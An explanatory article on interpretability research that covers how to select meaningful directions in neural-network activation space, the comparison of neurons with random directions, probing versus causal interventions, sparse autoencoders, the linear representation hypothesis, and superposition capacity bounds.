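# Selecting meaningful directions in activation space, and how many directions interact

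## What is a direction in activation space, and what makes one meaningful?

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists contain the information about the input available to later layers, but they don't come with labels. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what the numbers represent. They often treat a layer's list as a point in a space and look for directions in that space that represent something, such as fur in a photograph or a chatbot's refusal to answer.

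### One layer, one input

An activation vector is the list of numbers a layer produces for one input. A language model produces one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and an image network produces one for each position in the image. All the activation vectors a layer could produce make up its activation space, which has one axis for each number in the list. Activation spaces in large language models have thousands of axes, but three are enough to show how the operations work.

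Suppose a layer has three neurons that output 1, 3 and 2 for some photograph. The activation vector is then (1, 3, 2). A direction in activation space is a unit vector, meaning a vector of length 1. Each neuron has its own basis direction: (1, 0, 0) for neuron 1, (0, 1, 0) for neuron 2, and (0, 0, 1) for neuron 3. Other directions mix neurons. The direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), for example, combines neurons 1 and 2 and leaves out neuron 3.

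We read an activation along a direction by taking the dot product of the two (the projection), which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The photograph's reading is 1 along neuron 1 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 3 along d. A second photograph, with activation vector (1, 0, 3), also has a reading of 1 along neuron 1, so we could not tell the two photographs apart from that neuron alone. The second photograph's reading along d is only 0.6.

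Experimenters can also change an activation and run the rest of the network on the altered version. Ablation removes the activation's component along a direction. For example, subtracting 3 × d from (1, 3, 2) leaves (−0.8, 0.6, 2), whose component along d is zero. Steering adds a multiple of a direction. Adding 5 × d to (1, 3, 2) gives (4, 7, 2), whose component along d is 8.

Both operations can have side effects. In many networks a neuron's output can never fall below zero, so no photograph could produce the −0.8 that ablation left on neuron 1, and the later layers then receive a kind of input that never occurred in training. Steering along d also raised neuron 1 by 3, because the two directions overlap. Overlap also makes a direction's "contribution" ambiguous. The vector (1, 3, 2) equals 5/3 times d, plus 5/3 times neuron 2's direction, plus 2 times neuron 3's. If the layer really built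 the vector that way, d contributed 5/3, and the other 4/3 of its reading of 3 came from neuron 2's direction, which overlaps with d. Researchers who work with large sets of overlapping directions therefore often subtract a direction's estimated share of the sum instead of its reading.

Researchers hope to find directions that correspond to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, whether or not any method has found them. The term is hard to define more precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. Under the first, any function of the input is a feature, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat" does, even though it looks like a mixture of two features. Under the second, a feature is any property that humans understand, which would exclude chemical patterns that a network for predicting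 protein structures might represent but nobody understands yet. Under the third, a feature is any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third definition in mind, while admitting that it is slightly circular. Others use the word for a structure in activation space instead of a property of the input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such a structure a feature if it both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it.

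### The problem as it stood in 2017

In *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert studied GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. Their method starts from an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step to raise a chosen neuron's output, until the picture shows something that activates the neuron strongly. Because a neuron may respond to more than one kind of thing, they produced several pictures at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. The pictures for one neuron showed several kinds of balls, which is still a coherent idea, but those for another showed cats, foxes and cars.

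It is hard to think of a concept that covers those and little else. Examples like this led Olah and colleagues to suggest that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. Directions are the obvious wider class, since every neuron is a direction and so is every weighted mixture of neurons. But even three neurons give infinitely many directions besides the three basis directions, so we need a way to select the ones worth studying.

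*Feature Visualization* (2017) looked at random directions, some of which seemed interpretable, and interpolated between pairs of neurons. Neither method showed how to choose directions, and the paper reports having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether particularly meaningful ones exist. How directions interact is a separate problem. Interpolation can show how a small number interact, but "in reality there are hundreds of directions interacting". Google Research's blog announcement, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), explains that neurons "work together".

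Even if we selected meaningful directions and labeled each one perfectly, we could not predict from the labels alone how the directions act together. For example, a neuron in the next layer might output only the amount by which its input exceeds 4. If the input starts at 0 and two directions each add 3, either one alone leaves the output at 0, but together they raise it to 2. This output comes entirely from the interaction between the directions.

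### Four senses of "meaningful"

The 2017 article did not define "meaningful", and researchers have since used the word for at least four properties. They easily go from evidence for one to a claim about another. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) scored 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could suggest more than their methods establish. That share is rough because it depends on how one interprets verbs like "encodes".

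A direction may be meaningful because people can describe what activates it. The usual procedure is to collect inputs with high readings, write a description, and check whether it predicts the readings on new inputs. The check is needed because the first description can be wrong. In *Feature Visualization*, a single picture for one neuron suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads, but more varied pictures, some without eyes, pointed to fur texture. The real photographs that activated the neuron included a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture. Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction may do nothing in the network even if its description predicts well, and they cite work in which automatically written descriptions scored highly on random structure. The test can also miss important directions if networks represent things that humans have no words for, as the protein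 example suggests they may.

A direction can also be meaningful because a concept can be read from it. The researcher starts with a concept, such as "dog", and tests whether values along the direction show when it is present. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction best separates those with the concept from those without it. A direction that is easy to describe may still be poor at detecting the concept. For example, one that responds only to poodles misses every other breed of dog. A direction that does separate dogs from everything else may be hard to describe, because it may also vary with a dozen other properties of the picture.

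How well a linear probe detects a concept depends heavily on how one frames the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for distinguishing black discs from white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for distinguishing "my disc" from "your disc" reached 99 percent. Someone who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the network did not represent the board along directions.

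In the third sense, a direction is meaningful if the output changes when an experimenter ablates the direction or steers along it. A direction can pass the reading test perfectly and still fail this one, as an example with the three-neuron layer shows. Suppose the network's job is to tell outdoor photographs from indoor ones, and that across thousands of photographs the reading along d exceeds 2 whenever there is an animal in the picture and stays below 1 otherwise, so that d detects animals perfectly. Suppose also that the network computes its "outdoors" score as 0.8 × neuron 1 − 0.6 × neuron 2 + neuron 3. For the activation (1, 3, 2), the score is 0.8 − 1.8 + 2 = 1. Ablating d changes the activation to (−0.8, 0.6, 2), but the score is still −0.64 − 0.36 + 2 = 1. Steering by 5 × d also leaves it at 3.2 − 4.2 + 2 = 1. The score uses both of the neurons that make up d, but its weights on them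 cancel out any movement along d, so the network's answer does not depend on the information about animals that d carries.

Something close to this happens in real networks. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of nested brackets. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth from the activations correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Ablating the depth direction there did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. However, further interventions, on the quantities from which the attention mechanism computes its links, indicated that the depth and distance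 directions do help determine where attention goes. An ablation that has no effect in one place is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the direction elsewhere.

Passing can also be a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. The model was judging statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They broke its activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Each unit of that set, with its direction and its activation, is called a latent. Ablating 16 latents that aligned with the probe and to which the model's answer was sensitive flipped 13 percent of the answers. Ablating 16 latents selected only for alignment with the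 probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating 16 random latents flipped 1 percent. Ablating 54 latents of the first kind flipped 27 percent.

In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 flipped the other way, but the model became no more honest or accurate. The output certainly depends on these latents, but they seem to push the model towards answering "True" more than they help it distinguish true statements from false ones.

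A network can also depend on activations from which probes recover little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activation vectors at the objects' positions with vectors from another image flips the answer, although probes recover little about the count there. In the final layer, the vectors at these positions reveal the count, but replacing them no longer affects the answer. The experiments replaced whole activation vectors rather than single directions, but in both cases a poor probe result does not show that the network isn't using what was probed.

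Some theory addresses when reading and steering should agree. Lee and colleagues describe a result by Park and colleagues, who showed that a concept's probe direction and its steering direction can be unified by a suitable way of measuring angles in the space. The proof covers only the last layer, just before the network turns its activation into a prediction. For intermediate layers, experimenters have to test both reading and steering.

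In the last and most demanding sense, a meaningful direction is a unit of the network's own computation, one that independent methods find again. Successful steering cannot establish this, as the toy layer shows. The direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) has a dot product of 0.96 with d. If some other network's output did depend on d, steering along this nearby direction would shift the reading along d by 96 percent as much as steering along d itself, and would probably seem to work nearly as well. So successful steering along d would not show that d is the true unit. Barez and colleagues make the related point that a direction can steer language models towards or away from refusing requests without being the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

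*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique, leaves nothing out, and contains no unit that can be broken into smaller parts. In the paper's experiments, sparse autoencoders did not meet this standard. For example, a latent for "Einstein" split into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

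The most direct way to check whether a method finds a unique set of directions is to repeat it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Just 30 percent of the latents were common to the different runs. The latents that fail to recur may matter less than their number suggests. According to Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the stable latents carry most of the signal that matters for reconstructing activations and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually, but they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur, and different runs represent these subspaces with different directions. In that part of activation space,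 independent runs would agree on a plane or some other small subspace, and there would be no reason to prefer any single direction within it.

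## Are single neurons more meaningful than random directions?

Neurons are natural first candidates for meaningful directions, since every layer has a fixed set of them. Whether they are good candidates depends on how they compare with random directions. If random directions are just as easy to interpret, then a clear description of a neuron is little evidence about how the network organises information, because almost any direction could be described as clearly.

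### The dispute over image networks

By 2013, several groups had interpreted neurons by collecting the images that activate each one most strongly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) applied the same procedure to random directions, using images the network had not trained on. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke near the bottom, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The results looked similar for photographs in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that random directions are as interpretable as neurons, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. But they judged the images by eye and published no counts, so they could have missed even a fairly large difference in interpretability.

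Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted the neurons that matched human-labelled concepts instead of judging neurons by eye. They assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel, and compared each neuron with 1,197 concepts. For each neuron, they marked the places in the images where its output was in its top 0.5 percent. They then divided the overlap between these places and a concept's labelled area by the total area the two covered together. If the result exceeded 0.04, they counted the neuron as a detector for that concept. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size need to overlap by only about 8 percent to reach it. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

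For the main test, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of the 256-neuron activation space in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Each of the 256 new axes was a random mixture of the old neurons. The rotation loses no information, and the network's outputs stay exactly the same if the next layer first undoes it. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, whereas it should have stayed about the same if interpretable concepts lay in most directions. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

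This is much better evidence than a visual impression, although it covers only concepts that someone had labelled. The rotated axes still matched a fifth as many concepts as the neurons. *Feature Visualization*, published later that year, reported that random directions seemed interpretable less often than neurons. It gave no rates, and Olah and colleagues picked its pictures of random directions by hand because they were interpretable.

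### Why the neuron axes can be special

The rotated layer contains the same information as the original, so a difference in information can't explain why the rotated axes match fewer concepts. The usual explanation is the activation function, which transforms each neuron's value separately, so its effect depends on the axes. A common activation function replaces negative values with zero. If two neurons hold the values (1, −1), it turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Bau and colleagues could rotate AlexNet's layer without harm only because they undid the rotation before the rest of the network used it.

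Researchers use the term "privileged basis" for a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way. A neuron that stays at zero until its input is high enough can filter out weak interference from other features, while a mixture of neurons has no such cutoff of its own. Features that align with neurons may therefore have an advantage during training, but this alignment isn't guaranteed.

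Each layer of a transformer reads from a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it, using weight matrices for both. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted those matrices to match, the network would give the same outputs, apart from some details of how it rescales activations. So the architecture doesn't push features to align with the stream's coordinates. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network whose activation function makes its neurons a privileged basis. A matrix then mixes the neurons' values before the MLP adds them to the stream, so the coordinates of its output are not a privileged basis.

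If this explanation is right, neurons should be more meaningful than random directions in the convolutional layers of image networks and inside MLPs, but the coordinates of the residual stream should not be.

The prediction for the residual stream also assumes that the training method treats all axes alike. Adam, the standard method for training transformers, does not, because it adapts the step size for each weight separately. Its path therefore depends on the coordinates in which we write the weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trained a transformer with 124 million weights less efficiently after a random rotation of those coordinates. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, made copies of a transformer that differed only by rotations inside its attention heads, which leave the outputs unchanged.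 The copies remained equivalent under plain gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where attention goes differed by 56 percent. Axes can evidently influence training even where no activation function singles them out, though neither result shows that concepts follow the coordinates of the residual stream.

### Patterns along almost any direction in BERT

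An experiment on BERT, a language model from Google, fits the prediction for layers without a privileged basis. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer's activation vector at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of this vector, not MLP neurons. For each direction, they collected the ten sentences with the highest readings in one of four text collections. Two annotators then looked for anything the ten sentences had in common, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

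Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of sentences for neurons (80 percent), 27 of 33 sets for random directions (82 percent), and 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences (14 percent). These results give no evidence that BERT's neurons are more meaningful than random directions, but the experiment tested so few directions that it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

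The patterns also differed between collections of text. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they began with dates, and in novels they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one collection would have described the neuron clearly but wrongly. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

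Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences with the highest readings lie at one edge of the cloud of activation vectors, and sentences near each other there tend to be similar, whichever direction we choose. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so a new collection puts a different cluster of sentences at the edge. They compared the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without one (0.026 versus 0.010, on a scale from 0 to 1). Both scores are very low, so clustering may be only part of the explanation. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

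This weakens any method that relies on looking at top examples. If a random direction would produce a pattern among its top examples four times out of five, such a pattern is poor evidence for a direction's meaning. The top ten sentences also don't show how the other 99.99 percent of the 164,246 sentences in the Quora collection are arranged along the direction. Szegedy and colleagues compared directions by their top images, so their result might reflect the clustering of similar images more than any meaning in the directions.

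A description is more credible if it holds over the full range of readings and in more than one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked for this by dividing sentences into five groups according to their reading along a neuron, then counting how often particular words occurred in each group. In a single dataset, the frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9 percent of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some directions in BERT do keep their meaning across datasets.

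Random controls also matter for newer methods such as sparse autoencoders. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values still scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### Directions that capture more than neurons do

Even if single neurons are more meaningful than random directions, other directions may be more meaningful still. For example, a property like the angle of an edge may be spread over many neurons that each respond to one angle. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried to recover such properties with two standard methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA)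 looks for statistically independent components, whose directions need not be perpendicular.

Dey and colleagues first built a bank of 28 edge detectors that differed in three known properties: the spacing of the edges, their angle, and which side was dark. ICA recovered all three, while PCA missed the angle. In the first two layers of GoogLeNet, ICA recovered all seven properties they expected from earlier work on the neurons. PCA missed two of them in the first layer and one in the second. They judged success by looking at pictures, knowing what they hoped to find, and did not score individual neurons for comparison. The study supports the idea that mixtures of neurons can track known properties, but it doesn't show whether principal components are more interpretable than neurons.

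Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) did compare other directions with neurons in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They sorted activation vectors from an early layer of ResNet50, another image classifier, into 256 clusters, as many as the layer had neurons, and took one direction from each cluster. They used an automatic measure of visual similarity to score each direction by how much its top five images resembled one another. The cluster directions scored higher on average than the neurons, and higher than directions from PCA, ICA or a sparse autoencoder.

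The objection from BERT applies to a score based on five top images, and directions that point towards clusters of similar activations are especially likely to have similar top images. A second test partly answers the objection. A program was given images that strongly activated a direction and had to choose which of two new images also activated it strongly. It chose correctly more often for cluster directions than for neurons, even when the images came from the middle of the activation range.

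The similarity measure agreed only moderately with the choices of human participants in an earlier experiment, and only in early layers. Its score was at best 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clusters also outscored neurons in untrained networks, which have learned no features, so part of the clusters' advantage must come from the images and the architecture. The higher scores therefore do not establish that training placed features along the cluster directions.

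Klindt and colleagues also added neurons together in pairs. Most sums scored lower than the better of the two neurons, but a good fraction scored higher. Pairing helped least for neurons that already had high scores. Since some neurons look coherent alone and others only in combination, it makes little sense to ask whether neurons as a class are the right units. Neurons that mix features could result from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, but Shi and colleagues point out that they also arise without superposition, when perpendicular feature directions are not aligned with the neuron axes.

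### How strongly outputs respond to a push

The tests so far concern what activates a direction. In 2024 Heimersheim and Mendel used steering in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to compare directions by how much they change the output. A smaller push was enough to change the output when they pushed an activation towards another real activation than when they pushed it towards an artificial one with the same mean and pattern of variation. This looked like evidence that the model is especially sensitive to directions made of real features.

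Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Moving from an activation x towards another activation y means adding a multiple of y − x, which also removes part of x, and that removal has a large effect of its own. They therefore pushed x, in the middle of GPT-2's residual stream, along the difference between two other activations, and measured the change in the model's predictions over about 2 million tokens. With this change, directions from real and artificial activations had almost the same effect.

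Both had more effect than directions drawn uniformly at random. GPT-2's activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the matched artificial activations share this pattern. Most of the difference between "real" and "random" directions in the earlier experiment therefore seems to come from the overall shape of the activation distribution and from the removal of x. But a difference between two real activations mixes many features, so the corrected test could miss a strong response to a single feature.

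Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along the directions of sparse-autoencoder latents. Every set of latent directions they tested had more effect than uniformly random directions. Whether a set also had more effect than the matched artificial directions depended on the type of autoencoder and on how many latents it used at once. Directions from autoencoders that used fewer latents had larger effects. These experiments did not test the coordinates of the residual stream separately, so they are evidence that some directions matter more than others, but they don't show whether the coordinates are among them.

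### Neurons as units of computation

The strongest recent case for neurons comes from inside MLPs, where the activation function gives them a privileged basis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, meaning small sets of units that suffice for a task. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked units by estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest ranked, and fixed the rest at their average activations. If the model still preferred the right verb by the same margin, the units they kept were sufficient. They also ablated the circuit to check that the preference disappeared.

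Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the same MLP's output. The privileged-basis explanation predicts this gap, because an activation function acts only on the neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates, which helps explain why neurons had looked so much worse than sparse autoencoder latents. With an improved method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost completely, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of latents.

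Arora and colleagues then traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large effects in this example and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the six groups, steering changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. Changing a single neuron's activation could make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions.

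Some individual neurons are therefore meaningful in the causal sense, and people can describe what they do. The evidence is weaker for neurons in general, because those 23 were chosen partly for their descriptions and the other 234 have no comparable ones. A neuron can also belong to a small circuit for one sentence and respond to unrelated things in others. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

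As of late 2026, there is a good case that neurons are more meaningful than random directions where an activation function acts on them, but no comparable case for the coordinates of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argue that new dictionary methods should be compared with MLP neurons. For the residual stream, the results on GPT-2 suggest that the control should be random directions that match how real activations vary, because uniformly random ones are too easy to beat.

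## Why might concepts be directions, and how many can a layer hold?

Comparing neurons with other directions makes sense only if networks store information along directions in the first place, and they don't have to. A neuron could hold one quantity in the digits before the decimal point and another in the digits after it, so that 3.07 stood for 3 and 7. No dot product could recover the 7 alone, because the 3 would always affect the result too. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions whose scaled sum makes up the activation vector:

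h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ

Here h is the activation vector, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is the feature's value for this input, which is 0 if the feature is absent. For a photograph with a lot of fur and a little grass, h might be 2 times the fur direction plus 0.5 times the grass direction. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the hypothesis only requires the step from feature values to activation vector to be linear. Detecting the fur may still take many layers of nonlinear computation. Whether the hypothesis holds also depends on which features we include in the sum, as the probes for Othello discs showed.

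### Storing a feature and reading it back

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is the equation above. The second, linear accessibility, is that every feature has a probe vector whose dot product with h gives the feature's value to within a small error. Steering depends mainly on linear representation, and linear probes depend on linear accessibility.

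An example from Garg and colleagues shows why the two can involve different vectors. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "happy" along (1, 0) and "cat" along (0.5, 0.87). These directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.5. If "happy" has the value 2 and "cat" has the value 1, then h is (2.5, 0.87). Its reading along the "happy" direction is 2.5, which is too high because it includes half of "cat". The probe vector (1, −0.58) gives the correct value, 2, because it is perpendicular to the "cat" direction. The best vector for reading a feature may still be the wrong one for steering. Adding (1, −0.58) to h would raise "happy" but also lower "cat".

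With two features in two dimensions, we can find probe vectors that remove the overlap exactly, as long as the directions differ. This is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) further divides the hypothesis into a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Two studies can therefore both support the hypothesis while testing different claims.

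### Reasons to expect directions

The simplest argument is that the next layer can easily read a direction. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of h with a list of weights and then applies an activation function. If a feature lies along a direction, one neuron can pick it out in a single step, whereas the decimal-point scheme would take several layers to decode. Elhage and colleagues add that layers naturally produce directions, since a neuron that matches its input against a template gives a higher output the better the match. They accept that networks can build nonlinear representations, but their intuition is that these are generally inefficient.

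A more formal argument starts from how language models learn to predict the next token. The last layer's activation vector h summarises the text so far, and the model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The model makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of the dot product between h and that token's vector. The log of the ratio of the probabilities of "king" and "queen" is therefore the dot product of h with the difference between their vectors.

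Suppose that, whenever the text leaves the person's sex open, the probability ratio of "king" to "queen" is the same as that of "man" to "woman". Then h has the same dot product with "king" minus "queen" as with "man" minus "woman". If this holds for many texts, the two differences are equal within the part of the space that the texts' h vectors span. In that part, the model has a single direction for male versus female, whether or not the person is royal.

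Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this result. Their condition on the ratios holds when concepts are statistically independent, but they acknowledge that it may be restrictive, so they add an argument about gradient descent, the standard training procedure. When the text makes the person's sex clear, training keeps moving the probability of the wrong word towards zero. If the vectors for the texts stay fixed, this gradually turns "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" towards the same direction.

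The proofs rely on the strong assumptions that every concept is binary and that the next token reveals the value of every concept, which a word like "the" does not. The gradient-descent proof also covers only a simplified part of training, with one concept at a time. But in simulations, linear structure appeared even when Jiang and colleagues generated the relations between concepts at random, so the condition on the ratios is probably not necessary.

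*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) drops two of these assumptions, so concepts can take more than two values and tokens need not reveal them. It shows that h is then approximately a linear transformation of the log probabilities of each combination of concept values, given the text. For this to hold, the text and the next token together must almost determine the concepts, the token vectors must be varied enough, and the model must have learned the true next-token probabilities. There must also be a set of reference tokens that imply similar probabilities for the concepts.

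Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory on 27 pairs of inputs, each pair differing in one binary concept. In Llama 2 and Pythia, two families of language models, the difference between a pair's activations aligned with the weights of a linear classifier for that concept, and much less with the weights for other concepts. Because the classifiers were trained on the same pairs, some of this alignment would have appeared even if the theory were wrong.

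Both theories concern only the last layer. For earlier layers, the case for directions rests on the argument about dot products and on experiments.

### More features than dimensions

The equation for h allows more features than dimensions. A layer with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,000 perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference, which is error in reading one feature caused by other active features.

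Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to find out when superposition appears. Each input is a list of feature values. Each value is 0 with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix to compress it into a vector with fewer dimensions, and the columns of this matrix are the feature directions. To reconstruct each value, the network takes the dot product of the compressed vector with that feature's direction, adds a constant (the bias) and replaces negative results with zero (a ReLU). Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance.

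In one experiment, a network had only two dimensions to store five features of different importance. When all the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones in separate dimensions and dropped the others. At 80 percent sparsity, it stored the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never used superposition at any level of sparsity.

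Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which shows why both sparsity and the ReLU matter. Suppose two features share one dimension, each is present with probability p, and a present feature has the value 1. The layer stores the first minus the second, so a positive result means the first is present and a negative result means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the network's output is zero for both, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the layer instead stored one feature perfectly and always treated the other as absent, the error would be p.

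At p = 0.05, sharing gives an error of 0.005, while dropping a feature gives an error of 0.05. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. Sharing works much less well without the ReLU, because a linear reading can account for at most half of the variance in either feature, however rare the features are.

As sparsity rises, the less important features enter superposition first and the most important ones last. Elhage and colleagues also studied two features that had to fit into one dimension, and varied the importance of the second. Depending on that importance and on the sparsity, the network dropped the second feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

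### Three directions in a plane

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how interference depends on the input. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues found such triangles in their trained networks. If every active feature has the value 1, the readings are as follows.

| Active features | Activation vector | Readings along the three directions | After the ReLU |
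|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the result is exact. With two, each feature lowers the other's reading by half. The output still shows which two are active, but both values are too low. Doubling the output would correct them, but a single active feature would then read as twice its true value. With all three active, the directions add up to zero, so the activation is the same as when none are active. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can distinguish these two cases, because the layer no longer contains the information.

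The angles are the same in every row, so interference depends on which features are active together. This triangle would work well for three breeds of dog that rarely appear in the same photograph, but it would not work for fur, ears and eyes, which usually appear together.

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained arranged features' directions according to which features occurred together. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise directions close to each other. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. In a network with 10 dimensions and two sets of 10 features, where each set's features always occurred together, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and most of the overlap was between the sets.

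Overlap between directions can even help. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can raise each other's readings if their directions are similar. This makes the two concepts easier to read when they occur together, as they usually do, but it can cause errors for "Christmas in July".

### How many features fit

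A layer can hold far more directions than it has dimensions if the directions are allowed to overlap slightly. Garg and colleagues show this with a standard proof based on random directions. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, because the positive and negative terms in their dot product nearly cancel. By their formula, a layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold at least 28,000 directions whose pairwise dot products are all below 0.1 in absolute value. Doubling the number of dimensions squares this minimum, to about 780 million.

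These figures count directions, but the network also has to read features when several are active at once. Suppose at most k features are active, with values between −1 and 1. Each active feature can shift another feature's reading by up to the size of their overlap. In the worst case, all the shifts have the same sign and add up to k times the maximum overlap. To keep this total below a fixed error, the overlaps must shrink in proportion to 1/k. For m features, the layer width needed grows as log m divided by the square of the maximum overlap, so it grows as k² log m.

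The construction needs many dimensions when many features are active. For a million features and an error below 0.5, it needs about 5,500 dimensions if at most 5 features are active. If 200 are active, it needs almost 9 million, even though one million would be enough to give every feature its own dimension.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of directions and probe vectors can do much better. If the layer is too narrow, at least one probe must respond noticeably to 2k or more other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input containing only k such features pushes the probe's reading past the permitted error. The required width is therefore at least on the order of (k² / log k) × log(m/k). Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't avoid this growth for features that are either present or absent, because the network still compares a single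 dot product with a threshold. The ReLU helped in the triangle because only one feature was active, but the bound covers every combination of up to k features.

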